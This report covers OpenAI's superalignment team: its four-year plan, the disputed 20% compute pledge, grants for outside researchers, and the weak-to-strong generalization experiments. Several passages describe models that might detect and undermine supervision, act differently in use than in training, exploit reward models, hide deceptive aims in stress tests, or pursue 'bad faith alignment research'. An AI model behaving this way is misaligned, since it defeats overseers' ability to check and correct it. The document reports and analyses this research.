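# OpenAI's Superalignment Team and the Demand for Oversight of Superhuman AI

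## What was the superalignment team for?

Superalignment was a research team at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company also promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

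### Where human ratings stop working

The team began from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its scores to train the first model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Leike had worked on RLHF for years, first at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its success surprised him. He recalled in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview published by Daniel Filan (2023), that people preferred OpenAI's first RLHF models to an untuned model a hundred times larger on tasks that customers wanted to pay for.

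RLHF needs raters who can tell good work from bad. Suppose a model writes a million lines of code for a bank's payment system. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and could still miss a fault that appears only when distant parts of the program interact. In practice, the reviewer runs the program, sees that it seems to work and rates it well. A program with a hidden flaw then gets the same reward as a sound one. If the flawed program looks better when it runs, it gets a higher reward, and training moves the model towards code that looks right to reviewers.

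Leike made the same point about factual claims. Raters rank an answer higher when it sounds true to them, so RLHF trains a model to tell people what they already believe. This does little harm while raters are mostly right. It becomes a problem with a superhuman system, meaning one whose work in some domain people can no longer reliably judge without help.

### The July 2023 announcement

In OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever concluded that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", because methods like RLHF rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They thought superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, could arrive within the decade. In a footnote, they also worried that models might behave differently in use than in training,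 and might learn to detect and undermine supervision.

The stated goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which put the deadline in mid-2027. Leike gave Filan a rough timetable. After two years, the team would have a set of techniques it trusted, with mostly engineering left to do. After three, it would be nearly done with an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level. The team would spend the last year using that system to work on aligning superintelligence. Leike added that if AI progress slowed and no model was good enough for the job, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. OpenAI also required any solution to come with evidence that would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers.

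The automated researcher seemed an odd goal, and Leike called the plan "somewhat crazy", because it uses AI to solve a problem that building AI creates. He expected the team to grow from about 20 people to perhaps 30 by the end of 2023, and probably never past a hundred. He reasoned that if software did 99% of the tasks in alignment research, the same few people could get through something like a hundred times as much of it. Adding more software researchers would only require more chips, which is why OpenAI promised the team so much computing power.

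Leike sorted the tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing and running experiments, which he expected the rest of the industry to automate anyway. The second was specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve oversight or what to do next after a paper, and he wanted his team to make a difference there. The team had already tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on alignment tasks and found it "just not very useful".

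The team was only partly new. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike's earlier alignment team had pursued training with human feedback, training AI to assist human evaluation, and training AI to do alignment research. Most of its members joined the new team. Leike told Filan that the old team had a "practical" half, which aligned OpenAI's best current models, and a "scalable" half, which worked on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became a large product, the practical work moved to other teams, where probably more than a hundred people came to work on it. The scalable half became the superalignment team.

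### The three parts of the plan

To make the automated researcher trustworthy, OpenAI planned to develop a training method that would still work when people could not judge the output, to validate the resulting model, and to stress-test the whole process.

For training, the team focused mainly on scalable oversight, which Leike defined as a set of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. In the simplest version, one model writes code and a second, the critique model, criticizes it. A reviewer who would never have found a bug alone can often confirm it once the criticism points to the right line. In a more ambitious version, recursive reward modelling, a person and an AI assistant supervise the training of a new system on a harder task. That system can then help people supervise an even harder one.

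All of this assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike thought this was widely true. For example, choosing a good smartphone takes far less work than making one, and reviewing a paper takes less work than doing the research. But he had also seen AI assistance fail in preliminary experiments, where people who could not program tried to find faults in code with an AI's help and did not know what to ask.

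Filan raised the concern that ratings might also train the critique model to produce criticism that merely sounds good. Leike agreed that this was one of the main questions the team had to answer, and he proposed a way to measure part of the problem. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in an answer and train a model to distinguish the flawed version from the original. This shows how well the model can detect the flaw when training rewards it for doing so. Then they ask the model for ordinary written critiques and count how often these mention the flaw. If the model detects the flaw far more often than its critiques mention it, people relying on those critiques are missing problems that the model could have pointed out. Leike's group had published a version of this test in 2022, on a task other than code. The test is useful, but it covers only flaws that somebody has planted and can confirm are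 flaws.

Even with help, people can inspect only a fraction of what a fast system produces. The second part of the training method therefore dealt with generalization, which is how a model behaves on hard problems when people can supervise it only on easy ones. Collin Burns led this work. The researchers defined easy problems as those a small model already got right, and looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on all the problems. This work included the team's best-known experiments, in which weak models supervised stronger ones.

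Validation was meant to distinguish a model that is trying to help from one that is only pretending to, since both may give the same answers during training. The team wanted to keep its validation tests out of training, so that passing them would count as independent evidence. Some tests would search automatically for bad behaviour. Others would rely on interpretability, the study of a network's internals, and would use AI because a large model has too many parts for people to examine by hand. Earlier in 2023 Leike's group had used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Leike admitted that most of the explanations were not very good, but he valued the procedure because it could cover a whole model and researchers could measure whether it was improving.

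The stress test, or adversarial testing, meant deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's other techniques caught them. Leike compared it to hiring someone to break into your building, shake your hand and leave. A model might be trained to pursue a pointless hidden aim, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a harmless command, and to lie consistently about it. If the team's methods failed to expose a deception it had trained into a model, it had little reason to trust them on a system whose aims it did not know. Leike ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the company's control, because the model might succeed.

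### An objection, and Leike's answer

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the announcement's framing and its promise of resources but thought the plan would probably fail. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher is already a general intelligence, so the first step contains the problem the plan is supposed to solve. The later steps are worse, he argued, because each system has to align a more capable successor, and mistakes accumulate as in a game of telephone. He also expected automated searches for bad behaviour to backfire, because they would remove only the problems they could detect.

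Leike answered point by point in the comments, and Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #21* called the response excellent. Leike rejected the comparison to a game of telephone. He said that people align one system, that system suggests a better alignment technique, and people examine the idea before applying it to the next system. He compared this to the development of the first compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Programmers built a minimal compiler by hand and used it to produce better ones. In Leike's account, people would only ever have to align a system about as smart as themselves, not one much smarter.

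This is a good answer as long as people can tell a sound technique from a bad one. Leike conceded in the same reply that "bad faith alignment research" would be a way for an AI system to gain power it should not have. The dispute therefore depends on whether judging work is easier than producing it, and Mowshowitz had a fair point there. Leike had cited a 77% agreement rate among reviewers deciding whether to accept academic papers. Mowshowitz replied that at that rate at least one verdict in eight must be wrong, and that a deceptive system would do its damage in the cases that are hard to judge.

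Neither man could settle this in 2023, because no model was yet good enough at research to test it on. Their expectations were far apart. Leike saw an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually work. Traders on a play-money prediction market saw about a 15% chance of success within the four-year deadline, a harder goal, as Leike pointed out.

### Two meanings of demand

OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer. The line between the two is blurry in practice, but it matters for any claim about what companies will pay for. The forum post *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that work on making current models do what users ask attracts money because it makes the models more useful right away and researchers can quickly see whether it has worked. Work on superintelligence alignment has neither advantage.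 One commenter on the post proposed a workable boundary, which is that alignment for superintelligence has to succeed in domains where people are not good supervisors.

Some methods fall on both sides of that boundary. A model that finds bugs helps an ordinary programmer today, and might one day help people check code that no one could review alone. When the team launched, Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI-safety forum LessWrong, offered to bet that its work would look "pretty immediately economically useful", because OpenAI's culture would push it that way. Leike replied that some of it would, such as scalable oversight, but that most of it probably would not, such as interpretability and generalization. He also told Filan that the commercial success of RLHF had made companies more willing to invest in this kind of research. A company's willingness to pay for a better bug-finder is therefore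 weak evidence that it would pay for oversight it will need only once its systems surpass human ability.

The claim that there is no commercial demand for research on supervising superhuman systems can mean that companies will not fund it, or that they will not use what it finds. Salaries, grants and computing time are evidence about funding. Evidence about use has to come from how developers train and test their models, and whether the findings ever change a decision to release one. A company may fund years of research that it never uses, or adopt a method that a competitor or a charity paid for.

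Companies are likely to find alignment research hardest to act on when it gives them a reason to delay a release. Leike described the situation he most wanted to avoid, in which a company has a capable new system that is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried. Releasing it would earn a billion dollars a week, a figure he made up for the example. The company holds off for one week, then another, while the experts' tests stay inconclusive and the pressure to release grows. His remedy was to get much better at measuring how aligned a system is before anyone has to decide whether to release it.

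## What did the 20 percent pledge promise, and how much computing did the team get?

The computing power OpenAI promised is the most concrete evidence of how much it was willing to commit to this research. People who worked on or close to the superalignment team later told reporters that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A team that expected 20% would have good reason to object. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the July 2023 announcement didn't specify when the computing power was due or who was entitled to it.

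### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered the compute OpenAI could already use and the compute it had placed purchase orders for. The total was therefore larger than the capacity OpenAI was running in July 2023, though he did not say by how much. Compute ordered after that month did not count, so if OpenAI grew quickly, the pledge would soon amount to much less than a fifth of its compute.

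The cap was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it included future purchases. Leike himself left out the date when he wrote, in a post AIwire quoted, that "20% of compute is not a small amount". When Filan asked whether the team would keep roughly the same proportion as OpenAI acquired more compute, Leike said it depended on how things went. He said the team might need much less than the promised amount, or a lot more, in which case it would have to ask for more.

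In July 2023, Leike, one of the team's two leaders, gave Filan two reasons for choosing 20%. The share had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, and he thought it was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made, plausibly larger than all the others combined. But a much larger share would have made people doubt that OpenAI could deliver it and still train leading models.

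The words "over the next four years" were also ambiguous. In May 2024, Kahn (2024) cited a person familiar with the team's work in the *Fortune* investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, who said that OpenAI never gave the team clear rules for calculating the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for a total of 20%, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

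OpenAI was also vague about who would get the compute. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem, but added that it expected "many teams to contribute". The summary at the top of the same announcement introduced the team and promised the compute "to this effort" in a single sentence, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the team would get all of it. Leike hedged too, telling Filan that the 20% was going to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". On a strict reading, OpenAI owed the compute to a research problem, and the superalignment team had the main claim to it but not the only one. Even that reading does not cover OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

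### A fixed amount in a growing company

The pledge was based on a fixed amount of compute, so the team's share of the total depended on how fast OpenAI grew. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its capacity then tripled every year. It would have had about 250 units ten months later, when it dissolved the team, and 300 after a full year. If the pledge meant a constant fifth of the original capacity, the team would have had 20 units throughout the four years. Its share would have fallen from 20% to 8% after ten months and 6.7% after a year. If that fifth was instead spread evenly over the four years, the team would have had 5 units at a time, and its share would have fallen from 5% to 2% after ten months and 1.7% after a year.

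| | July 2023 | May 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity triples each year** | 100 units | 250 units | 300 units |
| Constant fifth (20 units) | 20% | 8% | 6.7% |
| Even spread (5 units) | 5% | 2% | 1.7% |
| **Capacity quadruples each year** | 100 units | 317 units | 400 units |
| Constant fifth (20 units) | 20% | 6.3% | 5% |
| Even spread (5 units) | 5% | 1.6% | 1.25% |

Threefold growth is close to what OpenAI has reported. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), gave the company's compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These figures measure electrical power, so they understate the growth in computing, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, allows for better hardware in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* and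 estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows around fourfold a year.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats Friar's figures as year-end values and converts them into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would provide the same computing power. The result is about 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, or 4.5 times as many. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 506,000 and 1.64 million, or 3.2 times as many. None of these figures goes back to July 2023, so any growth rate for the team's first six months is a guess. For the rest of the team's existence, annual growth of three to four times is a reasonable range.

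According to Friar's numbers, OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, so the promised fifth would have been roughly 40 megawatts. Two years later, 40 megawatts was about 2% of the company's capacity.

Growth in OpenAI's computing capacity makes the biggest difference to late delivery. A unit-year is one unit of compute running for a year. An even spread and late delivery both come to 20 unit-years over the four years. If OpenAI provided 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years, it would have to provide between 14 and 17 unit-years in the last. But if its capacity kept tripling, it would have nearly 5,000 unit-years in that last year, and the remainder would take about 0.3% of them. A constant fifth comes to 80 unit-years. With the same growth, OpenAI could deliver that entire amount in the fourth year with 1.6% of the year's compute. Undelivered orders or slower growth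 would raise these percentages, but the promise would still take a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute as time passed.

Late delivery of the compute would have suited the plan, because the team would need the most chips in the fourth year, when it intended to run an automated alignment researcher. A small allocation in the first few months would not have been a scandal, since Leike told Filan in July 2023 that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to spend the compute wisely.

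But the team also needed compute in the early years. Leike planned to try all the main scalable-oversight techniques and compare them in experiments. He wanted to find out whether using more compute for a critique model, or for automated interpretability, would help people supervise AI better. Without those experiments, the team would have had little to scale up in 2026 and 2027.

### What the team received

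About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller share through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, which was extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

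The team asked for more compute and did not get it. These refusals are more telling than the small budget, which alone could have meant that the team had not yet worked out how to use more. One source told Kahn that the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although it did publish its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and his article appeared only days after Leike resigned, when emotions were high. But Leike supported their account under his own name, writing on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months. The sources disagreed about when the problem started. Five said access got worse after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said the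 team had been short of compute from the beginning.

Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a figure for the team's share in a *New Yorker* article about Altman. Mowshowitz reproduced the relevant passages in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but its denial comes directly after the claim about hardware, so it is unclear whether the company also rejects the 1–2% figure.

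That figure is far below a constant fifth at every point in the table, and mostly below an even spread. With threefold growth, the 5 units from an even spread would have fallen to 2% of OpenAI's capacity only in the team's last weeks. If the team had 1–2% throughout its ten months, it received between a third and two-thirds of the compute that an even spread would have provided, and between 8% and 16% of a constant fifth. Fourfold growth would raise these fractions only slightly. The figure fits only late delivery. Under that schedule, the team's one or two units would have shrunk to less than 1% of capacity by May 2024, so a team with 1–2% would have been slightly ahead of schedule.

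These comparisons are probably too favorable to OpenAI, because they assume that the compute it had secured was the same as the compute it was running. If purchase orders had doubled the base to 200 units, an even spread would have given the team 10 units, or 4% of capacity after ten months, and 1–2% would have been clearly less than that. If the four people were estimating a share of OpenAI's chips, the team's share of its computing power was even smaller, because the team's chips were older.

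Some people may have talked to both *The New Yorker* and *Fortune*, so the two articles do not necessarily rest on ten separate sources, and nobody has published the internal budgets. But the accounts agree with each other and with Leike's public statements, and they leave little doubt that the team got far less than the promised 20 percent.

The defence that OpenAI planned to deliver the compute late is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. According to *The New Yorker*, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI's leaders had been planning to provide most of the compute in 2026 and 2027, she could have told him to wait. This is one reported remark, and she may have been thinking only of a constant fifth of OpenAI's compute, which would have been a real sacrifice for a company short of chips. It still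 suggests that nobody had drawn up a schedule for keeping the promise.

Mowshowitz goes too far in heading his summary of these passages "Superalignment Was Always Fake", because the team hired researchers, ran experiments and published the results. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of compute without deciding when to provide it, and then gave the team less than it would have received under any schedule that started straight away.

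### From one team to the whole company

After OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the compute no longer had an obvious recipient. On 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety at the company. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They wanted to know what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was actually spending. The senators cited the superalignment announcement and Kahn's article, but their wording was looser than OpenAI's. They left out the July 2023 cut-off and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made the question easier to answer with a yes.

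Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators nine days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported that he said the company would continue to uphold its 20% promise over multiple years. His letter again limited the pledge to the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" by the previous July. He also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for a specific team. The next day, Altman wrote on X, in a post NDTV reproduced, that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Neither said how much compute OpenAI had provided so far.

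Altman and Kwon had a point that the computing was not meant for one team alone, because OpenAI had said from the start that it expected other teams to contribute. But those teams were supposed to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and the announcement does not support widening the pledge to "safety efforts" in general. Such efforts can also include blocking harmful requests to ChatGPT or testing the next model before its release, and in 2023 OpenAI had described work of that kind as additional to the new project. If that work counts towards the 20%, the company can keep its promise without using any of the computing to study how people might supervise superhuman systems. This matters much more for judging OpenAI's willingness to fund that research than how many teams shared the chips.

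OpenAI does not appear to have published any account of the pledge since then. Friar's January 2026 post gives the company's total compute for three years but does not break it down by purpose. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since devoted to superintelligence alignment, and neither figure seems to be public.

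The four years end in July 2027. Until then, OpenAI can say that most of the compute is still to come, and nobody outside the company can prove otherwise. If it has not delivered the compute by that date, it will have broken the promise under any interpretation.

### Grants for outside researchers

OpenAI also offered money to researchers outside the company. According to Mowshowitz, *The New Yorker* reported that Altman had talked about endowing a prize before he came to favour an in-house team in the spring of 2023. In December of that year, *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme that OpenAI had set up with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half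 for compute and other research costs.

The programme covered the team's own research topics and related problems, such as whether a model's written reasoning is what actually led to its answer. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised them a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

It is unclear how much of the $10 million came from OpenAI. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but gave no source. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million. *The New Yorker* estimated that the compute OpenAI had promised was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which would be at least two hundred times as much.

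OpenAI does not seem to have published the total it paid out, but at least one award is on record. Oxford's Department of Engineering Science announced a grant in *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). The announcement came in November 2024, six months after the team ended, so the programme outlived the team that started it. The grant was for a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, to study the internal reasoning of language models under Philip Torr, a professor of engineering, and Christian Schroeder de Witt.

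The department put the acceptance rate below 2%. If OpenAI gave away the full $10 million in five grants of the maximum size, that rate would imply more than 250 applications, and smaller grants would imply many more. Some applicants probably applied because the money was quick and the form was short, and winners have an incentive to mention how many others lost. Even so, far more people wanted to do this research than the programme could fund.

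## What did the weak-to-strong generalization experiments find?

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI announced the grants and the superalignment team's first paper in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). In the paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether a strong AI model could learn a task well from a much weaker model that often got the answers wrong. On language tasks it usually could, and the strong model ended up performing well above the weaker one. On the task closest to the way OpenAI trained ChatGPT, it did only slightly better than the weaker model.

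Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people supervise a system much smarter than themselves. Earlier alignment researchers had mostly either worked on theory and toy problems or studied people supervising models less capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues wanted an experiment they could run on existing models that still had the central difficulty, a supervisor less capable than the system it supervises.

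### A small model in the human's place

They solved this with an analogy in which a small model, the weak supervisor, stands in for the human, and a large model, the strong student, stands in for the superhuman system. Experiments are quick because researchers can use any pair of models and any task with known answers, and don't have to recruit people.

It isn't obvious that the large student model should ever outperform its small supervisor. Suppose the task is to tell whether a film review is favourable, and the small model keeps mislabelling sarcastic reviews. A large model trained on those labels might learn to predict what the small model would say, including its errors on sarcasm. Or it might learn to identify favourable reviews, because it can already recognize sarcasm from earlier training on an enormous amount of text. In that case, the labels only have to indicate which of the abilities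 it already has to use.

The team hoped the second outcome would also occur when people supervise stronger models. If a model can write complicated code, it can probably also tell whether the code does what the user asked. People might then draw out that judgement with ratings that are sometimes wrong, even on code they could not check themselves.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers split a dataset in half and finetuned a small model on the correct labels for the first half. Finetuning means giving a model that has already learned from general text some further training on a particular task.
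2. The small model labelled the second half and made mistakes.
3. The researchers finetuned a large model on those labels, without showing it the correct ones.
4. They finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this result the strong ceiling.

To compare results across tasks, they calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

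PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor.

The PGR can make the student's performance look better than it is. In the example, the student recovers 60% of the gap but still gets 28% of the questions wrong. Calculating the PGR also requires correct answers. The researchers had them, but people supervising a superhuman system would not, so they could not tell whether their supervision had succeeded.

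All the models in the main experiments came from the GPT-4 family, rather than being the GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models OpenAI had released. They shared GPT-4's general design and training data, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability.

While developing their methods, the researchers checked results against the correct answers many times, which risked producing methods that worked only on the cases they checked. To guard against this, they kept GPT-4 itself and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

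### The three tasks

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, reading comprehension and sentiment. The researchers turned every question into a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a proposed answer was correct, so a model that guessed would score 50%.

The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. The models were given the moves leading up to a position and had to predict the best next move. The supervisor was trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 to train the student.

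The last task was reward modelling on the data OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Each example was a conversation with two possible replies, and the model had to predict which one a human rater had preferred.

The table gives the results of plain finetuning on the weak labels, with nothing done to improve on them.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | More than 20% even across very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Share rises |
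| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some closely matched pairs | Share falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

Student models outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on error-filled labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models.

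The chess results were less encouraging than the table suggests. The models had already seen games by fairly strong players in their general training, so they could solve some puzzles without any finetuning. Finetuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse at chess than they had been before. The PGR does not show this decline because it measures improvement over the supervisor, and these students were still better than theirs.

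### Why the reward-modelling result matters most

In RLHF, weak-to-strong generalization could make up for raters who approve a flawed program because it runs. The reward model would have to generalize well enough beyond their ratings to give that program a low score. If it mostly reproduces the raters' judgments, the program will get a high score. Recovering 10% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is much closer to reproducing the raters' judgments. For example, with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 70%, the student would reach 61%.

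Burns and colleagues concluded in December 2023 that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work. The peer-reviewed version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), changed "will likely" to "may". The second wording is fairer because the experiment showed that reward models learn poorly from small language models, which make different mistakes from people.

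The researchers did not know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks, and listed it as an open question. The 2024 version suggests that a model that has had only general training may not clearly represent which of two replies a rater would prefer. Raters' preferences between chatbot replies probably matter much less for predicting ordinary text than whether a review is favourable.

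A better score on this task would not have settled the question either, because the researchers stopped before the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF, where the main model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. A reward model that judges ordinary pairs of replies correctly may still give high scores to bad replies that no one thought to include. Burns and colleagues left it to future work to test whether their reward models would withstand such exploitation.

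The poor result also limited how OpenAI could use the research. The paper pointed out that if weak labels could align GPT-4, developers would save money on current models too. OpenAI already trained reward models for ChatGPT, so reward modeling was an obvious use for such methods, but they performed worst there. The researchers called the methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. The results supported Leike's prediction, made when the team launched, that most of its work on generalization would not look economically useful right away.

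Burns and colleagues wrote that if their findings never helped with current models, it would suggest they were on the wrong track. But they also warned that alignment researchers often prioritize methods that are useful today over setups that resemble the future problem. A company that funded only methods with an immediate use would have had little reason to continue this work after December 2023, whatever its value for superhuman systems.

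### Training the student to disagree

Plain finetuning trains the student to match its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data, the student would eventually match those labels perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. It does better only because training ends before then.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the final PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. But the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment, so they could use this method to measure the problem but not to fix it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later reached a similar conclusion mathematically, attributing the limits to the weak model's quality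 and to excessive training on its labels.

Students agreed with their supervisors too often, which was another sign of copying. On a yes-or-no task, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. The students in the experiments often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have shared some of their supervisors' errors.

The team's most successful remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible, and here the researchers added a term that rewards the student for standing by its own answers:

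L = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, h)

In this formula, s is the probability the student gives to "yes", w is the probability the supervisor gave, and h is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. For the largest students, it rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and then stayed there. For the others, it rose to 0.5.

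The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single blended target, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor gives it 0.2. Under plain finetuning the target is 0.2, so training pushes the student to reverse its answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.8, so the student becomes slightly less sure but keeps its answer.

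At that weight, the supervisor's label can't outweigh the student's answer on any single question. If the student's rounded answer is "yes", the target is at least 0.75, whatever the label. The supervisor has the most influence early in training, when α is small and the student is still learning what the task is. After that, the loss mainly strengthens the student's own answers, whether right or wrong, so the method works only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor.

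A student could also make the second term low by confidently answering "yes" to everything. The researchers prevented this by setting the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half of the answers in each batch became "yes", which matched the balance of correct answers in their data. This is easy for yes-or-no questions but impractical for tasks with many possible answers, such as writing a program.

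On the language tasks, the largest student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor by plain finetuning. With the confidence loss, it recovered nearly 80% and came close to the ceiling on many datasets. As intended, it also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. According to the announcement, GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is much better than GPT-2 but well short of GPT-4's normal level.

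The gains were uneven. The loss made smaller students slightly worse, as one would expect when the student is only slightly more capable than its supervisor. It also had little effect or hurt performance on some datasets, including those where larger models did worse even with correct labels. OpenAI acknowledged that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

### Intermediate models and unlabelled conversations

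For chess, the researchers tried a different method, which they called bootstrapping, because students learned reasonably well from supervisors close to their own size but badly from much smaller ones. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a larger one still. They used two intermediate models before reaching the final student.

Bootstrapping raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) for chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between supervisor and student widened, whereas under plain finetuning it stopped improving. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. The researchers thought this made sense because a wide gap had not been the problem in those settings.

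In chess, passing labels through a chain of models worked better than passing them directly from the weakest to the strongest. This has some bearing on Mowshowitz's comparison of the superalignment plan to a game of telephone, because it means errors don't have to accumulate. But the chain was only three steps long, and no one examined anything between steps, whereas Leike's plan relied on people examining each new alignment technique before using it on the next system. The 2024 version raised the possibility that repeated rounds would lead to model collapse, a gradual loss of quality when models learn from other models' output.

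For reward modelling, the researchers tried to make the task more familiar to the student before it saw any labels. They trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without labels showing which replies the raters had preferred. They included the worst replies as well as the best, so the text should not have revealed the ratings. They called this unsupervised generative finetuning.

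The extra reading raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model got the same extra training, so the comparison was fair. The extra reading brought the PGR to between 30% and 40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which again required the correct answers. They noted that people or stronger models might have written some of the replies, so the student may have picked up a little knowledge that its weak supervisor could not have provided.

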